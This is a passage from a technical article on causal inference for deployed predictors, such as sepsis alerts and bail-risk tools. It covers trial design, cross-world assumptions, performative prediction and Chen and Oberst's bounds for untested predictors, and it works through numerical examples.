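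In each arm, half of the fast-breathing patients are frail. The survival rate among fast-breathing patients is 75 percent without the alert and 80 percent with it, so comparing the arms gives the correct answer of five percentage points. Frailty affects both X and Y, but at any breathing rate it is equally common in the two arms.

Frailty would bias an estimate of breathing rate's effect on survival. In the arm without alerts, about 88 percent of slow-breathing patients survive, compared with 75 percent of fast-breathing ones. Frailty causes the whole gap, because breathing rate has no effect on survival in this example. Giving patients a drug to slow their breathing would therefore not help them survive. Chen and Oberst never ask what would happen if somebody changed X, so they can ignore this problem.

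The derivation also works for Zhang and colleagues' 2026 model, in which X and the true label Z share the noise term ε_XZ, if we hold both X and Z fixed. For a given patient type, R and M again depend only on the arm, and ignorability holds given X and Z. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ε_XZ is independent of ε_Y, but ignorability in a randomized trial doesn't require that either.

### Good hospitals that choose the predictor

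Randomization matters because hospitals that choose to deploy a predictor may differ from those that don't. Suppose half of hospitals have good staff (U = 1) and half have poor staff (U = 0). Survival is 0.6 + 0.2U whether or not the hospital has the predictor, so the predictor is useless. Hospitals with good staff deploy it with probability 0.8, and those with poor staff with probability 0.2. Among 100 hospitals of equal size, the expected numbers are as follows.

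| Staff | Hospitals with predictor | Hospitals without | Survival in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Poor | 10 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 50 | 50 | 70% |

Average survival is 76 percent at hospitals with the predictor and 64 percent at those without it, so the predictor appears to save 12 patients in every hundred. If nobody records staff quality, it is part of both ε_D and ε_Y, and step 3 fails. Adjusting for patients' vital signs on arrival won't help, because they carry no information about the staff in this example. Adding more patients would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

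The false effect is the influence of staff quality on survival multiplied by the difference in the share of good hospitals between those that deployed the predictor and those that did not, which is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. If good hospitals deployed with probability 0.6 and poor ones with probability 0.4, it would shrink to 0.04. If the original probabilities were swapped, so that poor hospitals were more likely to deploy, the predictor would appear to lower survival by 12 percentage points. Assigning deployment by coin toss gives an expected survival of 70 percent in both groups.

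Without randomization, a hidden cause of X and Y can also bias comparisons between patients with the same X. Suppose well-funded hospitals are more likely to deploy the predictor and also tend to admit patients with slower breathing. Funding affects D and X, while frailty affects X and Y, so neither is a common cause of D and Y. But both affect X, which makes X a collider. Among patients who breathe equally fast, those at well-funded hospitals are more likely to be frail than those at poorly funded ones. Comparing patients with the same X then compares groups that differ in frailty. This can't happen in the randomized trial because nothing influences both the arm and X.

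An analyst can also leave out part of a common cause by measuring it too coarsely. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) gives an example in which two variables copy the same number between 1 and 100. Someone who knows only that the number is at most 40 will still find the copies related, because if one is 10, so is the other. The four-equation sepsis model has a similar weakness, since its X records only whether the patient is severely ill. If the software uses the exact vital signs, it may fire mostly for the sickest of the severely ill, who are also the most likely to die. ε_R and ε_Y then both include the part of severity that X leaves out. Chen and Oberst avoid this by defining X as everything the predictor takes as input.

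### Patients who share a hospital

The independence discussed so far is between the noise terms for a single patient. Statistical analyses often make the separate assumption that different patients are independent. Patients at the same hospital share doctors, nurses and equipment, so their noise terms are related even when each patient's ε_D is independent of that patient's ε_X and ε_Y.

Suppose a trial includes two good hospitals and two poor ones, and gives two of the four, chosen at random, the same predictor, which has no effect on survival. There are six equally likely ways to choose the two. In four of them, each arm has one good hospital and one poor one, and the estimated effect is about zero. In another, both good hospitals get the predictor, and it appears to raise survival by 20 percentage points. In the last, both poor hospitals get it, and it appears to lower survival by 20 points.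 Because of randomization, the estimates average zero over all six choices, but a third of them are wrong by 20 points.

With 1,000 patients in each of four hospitals, an analysis that treated all 4,000 patients as independent would give a margin of error of about three points. A useless predictor would therefore sometimes appear to have a 20-point effect, far outside that margin. The remedy is to randomize more hospitals and calculate the margin of error from the variation between them.

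Interference, in which one patient's alert changes another patient's care, is a different problem. Alert fatigue that M does not capture can't simply go into ε_Y, because a noise term stands for background factors and fatigue is a consequence of the predictor. Randomization makes the trial arm independent of the nurses' fatigue at the start of the trial, but not of the fatigue that alerts cause afterwards.

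### How a trial can change the people in it

Raji and Liu show that the design of a trial can alter the effect it measures. In their models, the probability J that a judge follows a recommendation depends on the judge's earlier cases, and J affects the decision only when the recommendation differs from what the judge would otherwise have decided. They prove that, in general, the decision in one case then depends on which earlier cases came with a recommendation. The notation Y(r) is based on the assumption that this doesn't happen, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

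In one model, judges become more responsive as they see recommendations more often. Suppose a judge's responsiveness is J = 0.2 + 0.4s, where s is the share of the judge's cases that come with a recommendation, and that always following the tool would raise the share of people who face cash bail by ten percentage points. In a trial that randomizes cases, each judge sees a recommendation half of the time, so J settles at 0.4 and the measured effect is four points. If one judge sees a recommendation in every case and an identical judge never does, J is 0.6 for the first judge and the measured effect is six points, which is also the effect a court would get if it adopted the tool for every case.

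Limited capacity changes the effect in the opposite direction. Suppose J = 0.5 − 0.4h, where h is the share of all cases in which the judge sees a warning of high risk, and the tool rates half of all people as high-risk. Showing the tool in half of cases gives h = 0.25, J = 0.4 and again an effect of four points. Showing it in every case gives h = 0.5, J = 0.3 and an effect of three points. So a four-point effect in a trial could be an underestimate or an overestimate of the effect after full adoption. In general, going from half to full exposure changes the effect by aρ/2 in the exposure model and by −aργ/2 in the capacity model, where a is the judge's sensitivity to past cases (0.4 in both examples), ρ is the effect of always following the tool, and γ is the share of people it rates as high-risk.

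Real judges differ. If one lenient judge always has the tool and one strict judge never does, their habits will distort the comparison, just as staff quality did in the trial with four hospitals. Randomizing judges gives them realistic exposure to the tool, but it only works in a trial with many judges.

Raji and Liu argue that Imai and colleagues' test for influence between cases in the Dane County bail experiment couldn't have detected a judge responding to the average share of cases with a printout. The test reshuffles which cases had a printout while keeping the overall share the same. But if the judge responds to the average share, that response stabilizes after enough cases, and the order hardly matters.

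Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Varying how often each judge saw the tool changed its estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but had little effect on the estimate for white men. Lowering the threshold for a high-risk warning reduced the measured effect under the capacity model. Raji and Liu wrote these responses into the simulation, so the results show how much the design could matter if judges behave this way, which no trial has yet tested.

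### Independence within one world

Conditional ignorability takes one combination of output and performance at a time and relates its potential outcome, Y(r, m), to the output and performance that actually occurred. The full assumption of independent noise terms also restricts how potential outcomes under different interventions relate to one another. Statisticians call each set of interventions a "world", and they call an assumption "single-world" if it involves potential outcomes under only one set and "cross-world" if it links potential outcomes under two conflicting sets.

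*Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) treats the noise term of a variable as a list of the values that the variable would take under every setting of its direct causes. For a patient, ε_Y would list survival under every combination of output, vital signs and performance. If two noise terms are independent, every entry in one list is independent of every entry in the other, even when the entries describe settings that no patient could experience together.

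James Robins published a weaker model in 1986 that makes only single-world assumptions. Robins and Thomas Richardson later showed how to read these assumptions off a single-world intervention graph. To draw one, we split each variable we intervene on into two nodes. One node represents the value that would have occurred naturally and keeps the incoming arrows, while the other represents the value we impose and keeps the outgoing arrows.

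Chen and Oberst split R and M in this way. The natural R and M then have no arrows to the outcome. The outcome, now labelled Y(r, m), has arrows from X and from the imposed values r and m. Conditioning on X blocks every remaining path from the natural R or M to Y(r, m), since each passes through X, so conditional ignorability follows by d-separation. Adding a hidden cause of X and Y opens no new path, because no other arrow points into X.

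Shpitser and colleagues show that the single-world model is enough to identify ordinary effects of interventions, such as average survival if a hospital deploys a predictor. The single-world model requires far fewer assumptions than independent noise terms do. For three two-valued variables with every possible arrow between them, independent noise terms impose 94 more constraints than the single-world model, and for four such variables they impose 32,423 more.

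### How much of the benefit comes from trust?

Some questions do need the extra constraints. Suppose a hospital replaces its predictor and more patients survive. The new predictor may flag the right patients more often, or the nurses may trust it more. If trust explains most of the benefit, training the nurses might have worked as well as buying new software.

Let D be 0 for the old predictor and 1 for the new one, and let T be whether the nurse trusts it. Leaving patient data aside for simplicity, the equations are T = f_T(D, ε_T) and Y = f_Y(D, T, ε_Y). The direct arrow from D to Y now represents the predictor's outputs. The total effect splits into two parts:

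- Natural direct effect, through the outputs: E[Y(1, T(0))] − E[Y(0, T(0))]
- Natural indirect effect, through trust: E[Y(1, T(1))] − E[Y(1, T(0))]

Both include Y(1, T(0)), the patient's outcome if the nurse had the new predictor but trusted it exactly as much as she would have trusted the old one. No hospital can arrange this, because nobody can see how much a nurse with the new predictor would have trusted the old one at that moment. She could use the old one for a year and then switch, but that experience might affect her trust in the new one.

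With independent noise terms, Y(1, t) is independent of T(0), and there is a formula for the missing average. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) calls it the mediational g-formula:

E[Y(1, T(0))] = Σ_t E[Y | D = 1, T = t] · P(T = t | D = 0).

Suppose a trial of the two predictors produces these results.

| | Old predictor | New predictor |
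|---|---|---|
| Nurses who trust it | 50% | 80% |
| Survival when the nurse trusts it | 70% | 80% |
| Survival when she doesn't | 60% | 60% |
| Overall survival | 65% | 76% |

The formula gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 percent. Five of the 11 percentage points of total benefit are then due to the outputs and six to trust.

Another model fits the same results. Suppose that nurses who would have trusted the old predictor are better at using the new one. When they trust it, 90 percent of their patients survive, compared with 70 percent for other nurses who trust it. Whether a nurse trusts the new predictor is independent of whether she would have trusted the old one, so the average survival rate when nurses trust the new predictor is still 80 percent. When nurses distrust it, 60 percent of their patients survive, whichever kind of nurse they are. With the old predictor, both kinds of nurse have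 the same patient survival rate at a given level of trust. The missing average is now 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 percent, so the outputs account for ten points of the benefit and trust for only one.

Even a trial that randomized both the predictor and the nurses' trust would not distinguish these models, because they are identical in everything that happens within a single world and differ only in how trust in the old predictor relates to survival with the new one. With the single-world assumptions alone, the missing average could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, so the outputs could account for anything from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 35. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) addresses problems like this, where researchers give a range to avoid relying on a cross-world assumption.

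The hospital could instead ask what would happen if it deployed the new predictor and a random half of its nurses trusted it. Survival would be 70 percent in both models, and a trial could check this if somebody found a way to randomize trust. That answer is probably more useful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for training, although it doesn't explain how the original benefit arose.

The difficulty arises because trust has its own noise term. In Chen and Oberst's model, R and M have no noise terms, and a developer can compute both for any predictor without deploying it. Combining one predictor's output with another's performance therefore requires no guess about an unseen world. Variation in trust between nurses is part of ε_Y, and a developer can estimate average survival without separating it out.

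### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid would do without these noise terms. His *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) treats causal inference as a way to help people make decisions. A hospital deciding whether to deploy a predictor needs to know the probability of survival with and without deployment. Dawid needs only one outcome variable for this, with a distribution for each option, and he never gives a patient two potential outcomes at once.

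To connect records to the decision, Dawid adds a variable F for how the treatment came about. In the staff-quality example, F = 1 would mean that every hospital must deploy the predictor, F = 0 that no hospital may deploy it, and F = ∅ that hospitals decide for themselves. The records can be used directly for the decision if Y is independent of F given D. That condition fails here, because survival is 76 percent at hospitals that choose the predictor but would be 70 percent if every hospital had to use it. Dawid's approach therefore reveals the same error without noise terms.

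Dawid objects that noise terms add structure that no data can identify and no decision needs. The inputs to f_Y, including ε_Y, fully determine whether the patient survives, so chance reflects only facts that nobody has recorded. Beckers quotes an earlier article in which Dawid and Didelez say it is odd to make such determinism "the cornerstone of a general theory of causality". In the first sepsis example, 40 percent of severely ill patients died without an alert and 30 percent died with one. Two sets of equations fitted these rates but disagreed about how many patients the alert saved and killed. A hospital that wants fewer deaths would make the same choice under either set.

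Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, agree with Dawid that the assumption of independent noise terms is untestable and unnecessary for most purposes. They keep potential outcomes, but restate Dawid's theory in a form that matches single-world intervention graphs. A randomized trial supports the same estimate of average survival under a predictor in all of these frameworks, so the choice between them matters little for that estimate.

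Pearl's side replies that people also ask about individuals. If a patient died after the alert failed to fire, the family may want to know whether an alert would have saved them. The survival rates of two groups don't answer that, and Pearl holds that such questions can only be defined in a deterministic framework. On this view the noise terms stand for real things, and the probabilities describe our ignorance of them. In a passage quoted by Beckers, Tian and Pearl list a person's physiology, history and state of mind, and the timing of the exposure. Data can limit the answer even when they cannot settle it. For the severely ill patients, the death rates imply that the alert saves between 10 and 40 percent, even if nobody knows which ones.

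Dawid's side can respond that the limits depend on assuming that every patient has a definite outcome under each option, which is the point in dispute. Beckers takes a position between the two. He argues that even in a deterministic world, the variables we use may be too coarse for a deterministic model, and that inventing more variables to remove the chance adds nothing real. But he thinks questions about individuals still have answers. If a model includes every real cause of the outcome and some chance remains, Beckers treats a patient's outcome with an alert and the same patient's outcome without one as independent, because nothing real is left to connect them.

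For the severely ill patients, this would mean that the alert saves 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent of them and kills 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent, again a net benefit of ten percentage points. But those figures would be right only if severity and the alert were the only causes, and a patient's general constitution obviously matters too. Beckers suggests that this requirement is easiest to meet for systems that people have built, such as computer programs. The software that produces the alert might meet it, but it is much harder to believe that the patient does.

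## Why predictions computed from their inputs are hard to learn from

A hospital can run a sepsis alert for years and still be unable to tell from its records whether the alert works. Suppose the software calculates a risk score from 0 to 10 and issues an alert whenever the score is above 7. Every patient who scores 8 then gets an alert. If 70 percent of these patients survive, the alert may have raised their survival rate from 60 percent, or it may have made no difference. The records fit both explanations equally well because no patient scored 8 without getting an alert, and ten more years of records under the same rule would not change this.

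Predictions computed from their inputs are hard to learn from because overlap fails. Patients with the same X all have the same R. To learn how patients with a score of 8 would do without an alert, we would need E[Y | R = 0, X = x], but there are no such patients to average over. The difficulty does not come from a hidden common cause, since conditional ignorability holds trivially if the noise terms are independent: R is constant given X, and a constant is independent of everything.

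The first sepsis table had overlap because its X recorded only two levels of severity. An analyst could restore overlap here by grouping scores of 6 to 8, but the patients in that group without an alert would be the milder cases, so the comparison would mix the effect of the alert with the effect of the vital signs used to compute it. Recording X exactly removes this confounding but also removes the overlap.

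A trial that randomizes hospitals restores some overlap, because patients with a score of 8 in the control arm get no alert, but it can still leave gaps. In an example from Chen and Oberst, a trial compares no alert with an alert at one threshold, and the developer later wants to lower the threshold. If the old threshold was 7 and the new one is 4, patients with scores between 4 and 7 got no alert in either arm, so the trial can at best bound what an alert would do for them.

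### Training a second model on recorded predictions

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when ordinary records are enough to learn the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. Their causal model has three equations:

- X = ε_X
- R = Π(X, ε_R)
- Y = g(X, R) + ε_Y

The model includes the noise term ε_R only to allow for randomized predictors, and an ordinary predictor has no such noise. The model has no M, on the assumption that a predictor affects a person only through its prediction for that person. One of the paper's examples is a bank that charges higher interest to clients with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely.

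The goal is to identify E[Y | X = x, do(R = r)] for every x and r. With this function, one could evaluate a new predictor π_e without deploying it, by setting r to π_e(x) for each person.

A model trained to predict Y from X alone is inadequate because what it learns includes the effect of whichever predictor was running at the time. If g(X, R) = g_1(X) + αR and the bank switches to π_e, the model's mean squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two predictors' outputs. With α = 0.5 and outputs that differ by 2, it rises by 1. The obvious next step is to record each prediction and give it to a second model as an extra input.

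This fails in general too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the old predictor π is deterministic and its outputs affect outcomes, no amount of data identifies the function. The proof constructs a rival to the true g:

h(x, r) = g(x, π(x))

The rival h ignores r and uses π(x) instead. It agrees with g on every recorded case, because r = π(x) in all of them. When a new predictor gives someone a different output and the difference affects the outcome, h is wrong, but the old records contain no evidence against it.

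In practice, adding the predictions can do harm. The researchers fitted a linear predictor to US Census Bureau income data for 195,665 people in California and simulated an effect of the predictions on outcomes. They then tested the second model on a new predictor, trained on shuffled incomes so that its outputs would be very different.

Suppose a person's inputs alone imply an outcome of 40, the old predictor outputs 40, and α = 0.5, so the recorded outcome is 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60. The old prediction matches the direct effect of the inputs for everyone, so the second model learns that the outcome is always 1.5 times the prediction. If the new predictor outputs 10 for this person, the true outcome is 45, but the second model forecasts 15, an error of 30. A model trained without the predictions would forecast 60, an error of 15.

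### Randomized predictions

The most reliable solution is to add randomness to the predictor's outputs. The records then contain people with the same inputs but different outputs, and comparing them directly gives the output's effect. This requires output overlap, meaning that any output π_e might give to a person with inputs x must also have been possible under the old predictor. If the sepsis software silenced one alert in twenty at random, about 50 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 8 would have no alert, and they would be no healthier on average than the other 950.

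Some systems already have randomness. For example, an organization may add noise to its predictions to protect privacy. In the census experiment, adding even a small amount of random noise to the predictions allowed the second model to do as well as one trained on data from the new predictor itself.

That last result depends heavily on the simulation's linear form. If the effect of a prediction is linear, small variations reveal its slope, and the same slope applies to changes of any size. Without that assumption, noise that moves an interest rate by a tenth of a point provides little evidence about the effect of moving it by five points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even in their linear setting, errors grew as the new predictor's outputs moved further from the old ones.

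### A predictor more complex than the outcome

Records from a deterministic predictor can be enough to separate the effect of the prediction from the direct effect of the inputs if the prediction is a more complicated function of the inputs than their direct effect is. Suppose the true outcome is 2x + 3r and the predictor computes r = x² + x. The outcome in the records is then 5x + 3x². If we know that the direct effect of x is a straight line, the x² term can only have come through the prediction. The effect of r must therefore be 3, which leaves 2 for the direct effect of x. If the predictor had been r = x, the recorded outcome would be 5x, and we couldn't tell how much of the 5 came from each effect.

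In general, the outcome must have the form g_1(X) + αR, where g_1 belongs to a known class of functions that is closed under addition and scaling, and the predictor must lie outside that class. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a predictor overparameterized. In their tests with small neural networks, a network with three hidden units produced the direct effect, and recording the predictions began to help once the predictor had more than three.

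The weak point is the claim about g_1. If the alert did nothing and the direct effect of x were 5x + 3x², the records would be identical. Data from one predictor can't rule this out, so an analyst has to know in advance that the direct effect is simple. The researchers argue that there's no reason to expect the direct effect and the effect of the prediction to have similar shapes. But developers fit a predictor to outcomes, so if the relationship between survival and breathing rate is curved, a good predictor will curve in the same way. A predictor may therefore be complicated because the relationship it was fitted to is complicated.

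### A jump at the threshold

An alert offers a third way to separate a prediction's effect from that of its inputs, because it switches on abruptly at a threshold while the patient's condition changes smoothly. Suppose survival falls gradually to 76 percent as the score rises to 7, and is 84 percent just above 7. Patients with scores of 6.99 and 7.01 are almost equally ill, so the extra eight percentage points must come from the alert. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If hospital policy also sends a senior doctor to every patient with a score above 7, the jump combines the effects of the alert and the doctor's visit.

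The comparison is valid only near the threshold. To extend it to other scores, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the outcome separates into g_1(X) + g_2(R), where X is continuous, g_1 is differentiable and R takes at least two values. Under this assumption, the alert adds eight points to survival for everyone, so the slope of survival against the score is the same with and without the alert. The slope from the records and the effect from the jump at the threshold together determine survival for every combination of score and output.

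Separability is hard to believe for a sepsis alert, because a patient with a 97 percent chance of survival cannot gain eight points. Chen and Oberst also suggest that alerts may do little for the most obvious cases, because clinicians are already watching those patients. So the jump is good evidence about moving the threshold from 7 to 6.8, but poor evidence about moving it to 4.

In the census experiment, rounding the predictions to four values was enough for the second model to match the one trained on the new predictor's data. The researchers also tried a second model of the wrong form, on the census data and a credit-scoring dataset. It still did well unless the old and new predictors were almost unrelated, though leaving the predictions out was slightly better when their effect was very weak. The researchers specified the effect of the predictions in every test, so the results confirm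 that the method works when its conditions hold or nearly hold, but not that those conditions hold for real loans or patients. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise developers to change a predictor in small steps and to record its outputs, which few public datasets include.

### Arrows that independence tests miss

Determinism also affects what we can infer from a causal graph. With independent noise terms, d-separation guarantees independence. The converse, that every independence in the data corresponds to blocked paths in the graph, is a separate assumption called faithfulness. Most algorithms that infer a graph from data rely on it, according to *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020). Faithfulness can fail by coincidence, as when an alert speeds up treatment but distracts nurses and the two effects cancel exactly. It also fails, without any such coincidence,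 when one variable is a function of another.

Suppose an alert (R) is computed only from vital signs (X), and antibiotics (A) depend only on the alert, so that the graph is X → R → A. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains why the PC algorithm, a standard method that removes the edge between two variables if it finds them independent given others, fails on such a chain. Given X, R is constant and therefore independent of A, so PC removes the edge between R and A. Given R, X is independent of A, so PC also removes the edge between X and A. This leaves antibiotics unconnected, although the alert is their only cause. D-separation, written with a capital D, extends the usual d-separation rule to account for the additional independences that arise when one variable is computed from others.

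Chen and Oberst's model of a cluster trial has the same problem. Its graph includes D → Π → M. Given the trial arm D, both Π and M are constant and therefore independent, although an arrow joins them. Given Π and X, the output R and the performance M are also constant, so both are independent of survival, even if the alert saves many lives. An algorithm that removed arrows between conditionally independent variables would delete the effect that the trial was meant to measure.

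Merging variables solves only part of this. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail inside a group of variables and still hold between groups. Treating D, Π and M as one variable would hide the independence between Π and M. But R would still be a function of that variable and X, and there would be no separate M for estimating the effect of a new predictor.

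Chen and Oberst state in an appendix that they assume faithfulness. Taken literally, this contradicts their own equations, because Π and M are independent given D whatever the functions are. No distribution could satisfy both, so the theorems would apply to nothing. Fortunately, the proofs don't need the assumption. They use these independences:

- Y(r, m) is independent of (R, M) given X.
- X is independent of D and of Π.
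- Y is independent of D given X, R and M.

Each result follows from blocked paths in the graph. Independent noise terms guarantee that blocked paths imply independence, even when some variables are deterministic. None of the proofs infer a missing arrow from an independence, so Chen and Oberst could delete the faithfulness assumption and keep every result.

Overlap assumptions need similar care, because some contradict a deterministic predictor. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) calls an overlap condition consistent with a set of functional variables if at least one model satisfies both. We can always consistently assume that each treatment value occurs for somebody. For the sepsis software, we can therefore assume that some patients have alerts and others don't, but not that both kinds exist at every score.

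### Testing for an effect with a coin toss

Researchers may want to know whether a prediction changes outcomes at all before they estimate how it changes them. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test for this that developers can run before they train a predictor. The developers set the prediction for each case to 0 or 1 by coin toss, record the outcome, and use a chi-squared test to compare the outcome rates of the two groups.

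The coin matters because a good classifier makes its two groups as different as possible, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody saw the predictions.

If p_0 and p_1 are the outcome rates under the two predictions, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases per group as

N = 3.841 × [2(p_0 + p_1) − (p_0 + p_1)²] / [2(p_0 − p_1)²],

where 3.841 is the chi-squared value that marks significance at the 5 percent level. In the first sepsis table, 40 percent of severely ill patients died without an alert and 30 percent died with one. The rates add up to 0.7 and differ by 0.1, so N = 3.841 × (1.4 − 0.49) / 0.02, or about 175 patients per group.

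This number is too small for planning a study. The researchers derive the formula by calculating the test statistic for the results that N cases per group would produce on average, then setting it equal to 3.841. With 175 patients per group, the average result therefore falls exactly on the threshold. Chance pushes the actual result above or below it about equally often, so the test misses a real ten-point difference about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time, a common standard for trials, takes about 356 patients per group.

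Detecting a smaller effect requires far more cases, because N depends on the square of the difference. Across all the patients in the sepsis table, the death rate was 12 percent without alerts and 10 percent with them. For that difference, the formula gives about 1,880 patients per group, and about 3,840 per group are needed for 80 percent power. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of outcome rates that a study of a given size can't reliably distinguish.

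A study of any size can miss an effect that differs between patients, because the test compares only overall rates. In this invented example, the alert helps the sicker patients and harms the others by causing overtreatment.

| Patients | Survival without alert | Survival with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker half | 60% | 70% |
| Healthier half | 90% | 80% |
| All | 75% | 75% |

The alert changes survival by ten points for everyone, yet the test would detect no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that when effects vary this way, their test can show that predictions influence outcomes but cannot rule it out. Testing each half separately would reveal the effects here, but only if someone chose the right halves and each had enough patients.

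They found no existing dataset built to study such effects, so for a real-world case they used data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated left or right placement as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of placement on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 recommendations. The case shows that the test can work on real records, but a position on a web page is not a prediction about anyone, so we can learn little from it about how patients or borrowers respond to predictions.

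### What random predictions cost

If sepsis alerts work, randomizing them would harm the patients with sepsis whose alerts are suppressed. False alerts may also lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that random predictions in lending would mean random interest rates, which regulations do not currently allow. These objections are strongest for a predictor that doctors already have good reason to trust, and weaker when nobody knows whether the predictions help, which is also the usual justification for randomizing a new drug.

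Randomizing also changes how people respond to the predictor. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. Alerts assigned by coin toss would be right only one time in ten. Staff would soon ignore them, as they would in a trial arm where the alert always fires. The test would then compare Y(1, m) with Y(0, m) for a very low m, and could miss a large effect that a good predictor would have.

Adding a little randomness to a good predictor does less damage, but still lowers its precision substantially. The earlier predictor fires for 100 patients in every 1,000 and is right for 50 of them. If the software reverses one output in twenty at random, it fires for about 140 patients and is still right for only about 50, so its precision falls from 50 to 36 percent. Most of the new false alerts come from the many patients who didn't have sepsis and would have had no alert. Randomizing only near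 the threshold would add fewer false alerts, but it would provide overlap only for patients near the threshold.

Chen and Oberst randomize hospitals instead of alerts partly for this reason. Gower-Winter and Krempl think it may be wrong to deploy a predictor at all if its effects are subtle, random predictions are too costly or unethical to use, and no other method can detect what it does to people.

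## Bounding the effect of a predictor that was never in the trial

A trial of old predictors rarely determines E[Y(π_e)], the average survival if a hospital ran a new version, π_e. The new version may raise alerts for patients who never had one in the trial, and it will rarely perform exactly as well as an old one did. Chen and Oberst add three assumptions to their causal model, which together give the lowest and highest average survival consistent with the trial.

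### Three added assumptions

The first is performance monotonicity. For a given output, better performance never makes a patient worse off:

Y(r, m) ≤ Y(r, m′) whenever m < m′.

A better-performing predictor can still do harm under this assumption because it may stop issuing alerts for patients who needed them, which changes r as well as m.

The second assumption is that there is a neutral output r for which Y(r, m) is the same for every m. Examples are a sepsis alert staying silent or, potentially, diagnostic software deferring to the doctor. The control arm then provides data on what happens when any predictor gives that output.

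Finally, the outcome must lie between known limits, Y_min and Y_max. Survival meets this condition because it is either 0 or 1. For hospital costs, someone has to choose a maximum, and a higher maximum gives wider bounds.

### What the trial allows for each kind of patient

For each kind of patient, Chen and Oberst look for trial arms in which those patients received the output that π_e would give them.

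| Output of π_e | Arms with the same output | Lowest survival | Highest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | At least one | Rate in those arms | Same rate |
| Alert | One with equal performance | Rate in that arm | Same rate |
| Alert | Only worse-performing arms | Rate in the closest one | 100% |
| Alert | Only better-performing arms | 0% | Rate in the closest one |
| Alert | Both worse and better arms | Rate in the closest worse arm | Rate in the closest better arm |
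| Alert | None | 0% | 100% |

"Closest" means closest to π_e in performance. The overall bounds, L(π_e) and U(π_e), are the averages of the last two columns over all patients. The row for equal performance rarely applies, because two predictors almost never have exactly the same M.

The bounds can be narrow or too wide to be much use, depending on the update. Suppose a trial compared no alert with the earlier predictor, which fires above a score of 7, and had the following results, invented for illustration.

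| Score | Patients per 1,000 | Survival without alert | Survival with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 60 | 70% | 80% |
| 7 to 8 | 40 | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 4 to 7 | 200 | 90% | no data |
| Below 4 | 700 | 95% | no data |

Of every 1,000 patients, 920 survive without the alert and 930 with it. Suppose the developer raises the threshold to 8, which improves precision. The 60 patients above 8 still get an alert, from a better-performing predictor, so between 48 and 60 of them survive. The other 940 get no alert, and 878 of them survive, as in the control arm. The total is therefore between 926 and 938, which is certainly better than the 920 with no alert but may be better or worse than the 930 with the old version.

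Lowering the threshold to 4 gives a much wider range. The 200 patients with scores between 4 and 7 would now get an alert. None of them got one in the trial, so anywhere from none to all of them might survive. The precision also falls from 50 to 25 percent, so the old results for the 100 patients above 7 are only an upper limit, and between 0 and 85 of them could survive. Adding the 665 survivors with scores below 4 gives a total between 665 and 950.

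The lower figure would require every patient with an alert to die. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic and suggest assuming that alerts do no harm except through their effect on performance. The range then becomes 920 to 950. But 920 is the survival without an alert, so the calculation only returns what the analyst assumed.

Zhang and colleagues found similarly wide bounds when they applied the 2025 method to their simulated judges. They lowered an alert's threshold so that it flagged 80.2 percent of defendants instead of 28.1 percent. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the upper and lower bounds were 0.70 apart, and the 52 percent of defendants who were newly flagged account for 0.52 of that gap.

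### A more accurate predictor with worse results

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulation small enough to work through by hand. Patients fall into four equally common groups, and M is accuracy, the share of all patients for whom the output is correct.

| X | Risk of disease | Survival without alert | Survival with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.1m |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 + 0.1m |
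| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 + 0.1m |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 + 0.1m |

The trial has two predictors and a control arm without alerts. π_1 alerts only for X = 1. The alert is correct for 70 percent of that group, and the absence of an alert is correct for 10, 40 and 50 percent of the other three groups, so the accuracy of π_1 is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.5)/4 = 0.425. π_2 alerts for X = 2 and X = 3 and has an accuracy of 0.375.

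The developer then proposes two new predictors. One, π_123, alerts for X = 1, 2 and 3. The other, π_01, alerts for X = 0 and 1.

For π_123, the group with X = 0 gets no alert, so its survival is exactly 0.3. The other groups get an alert, and for each one the trial includes a less accurate predictor that also alerted. Survival in those arms gives lower limits of 0.9425 for X = 1 (from π_1), and 0.8375 for X = 2 and 0.7375 for X = 3 (both from π_2). The trial includes no predictor more accurate than π_123 that could give an upper limit, so that limit is 1 for all three groups.

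- L(π_123) = (0.3 + 0.9425 + 0.8375 + 0.7375)/4 = 0.704
- U(π_123) = (0.3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.825

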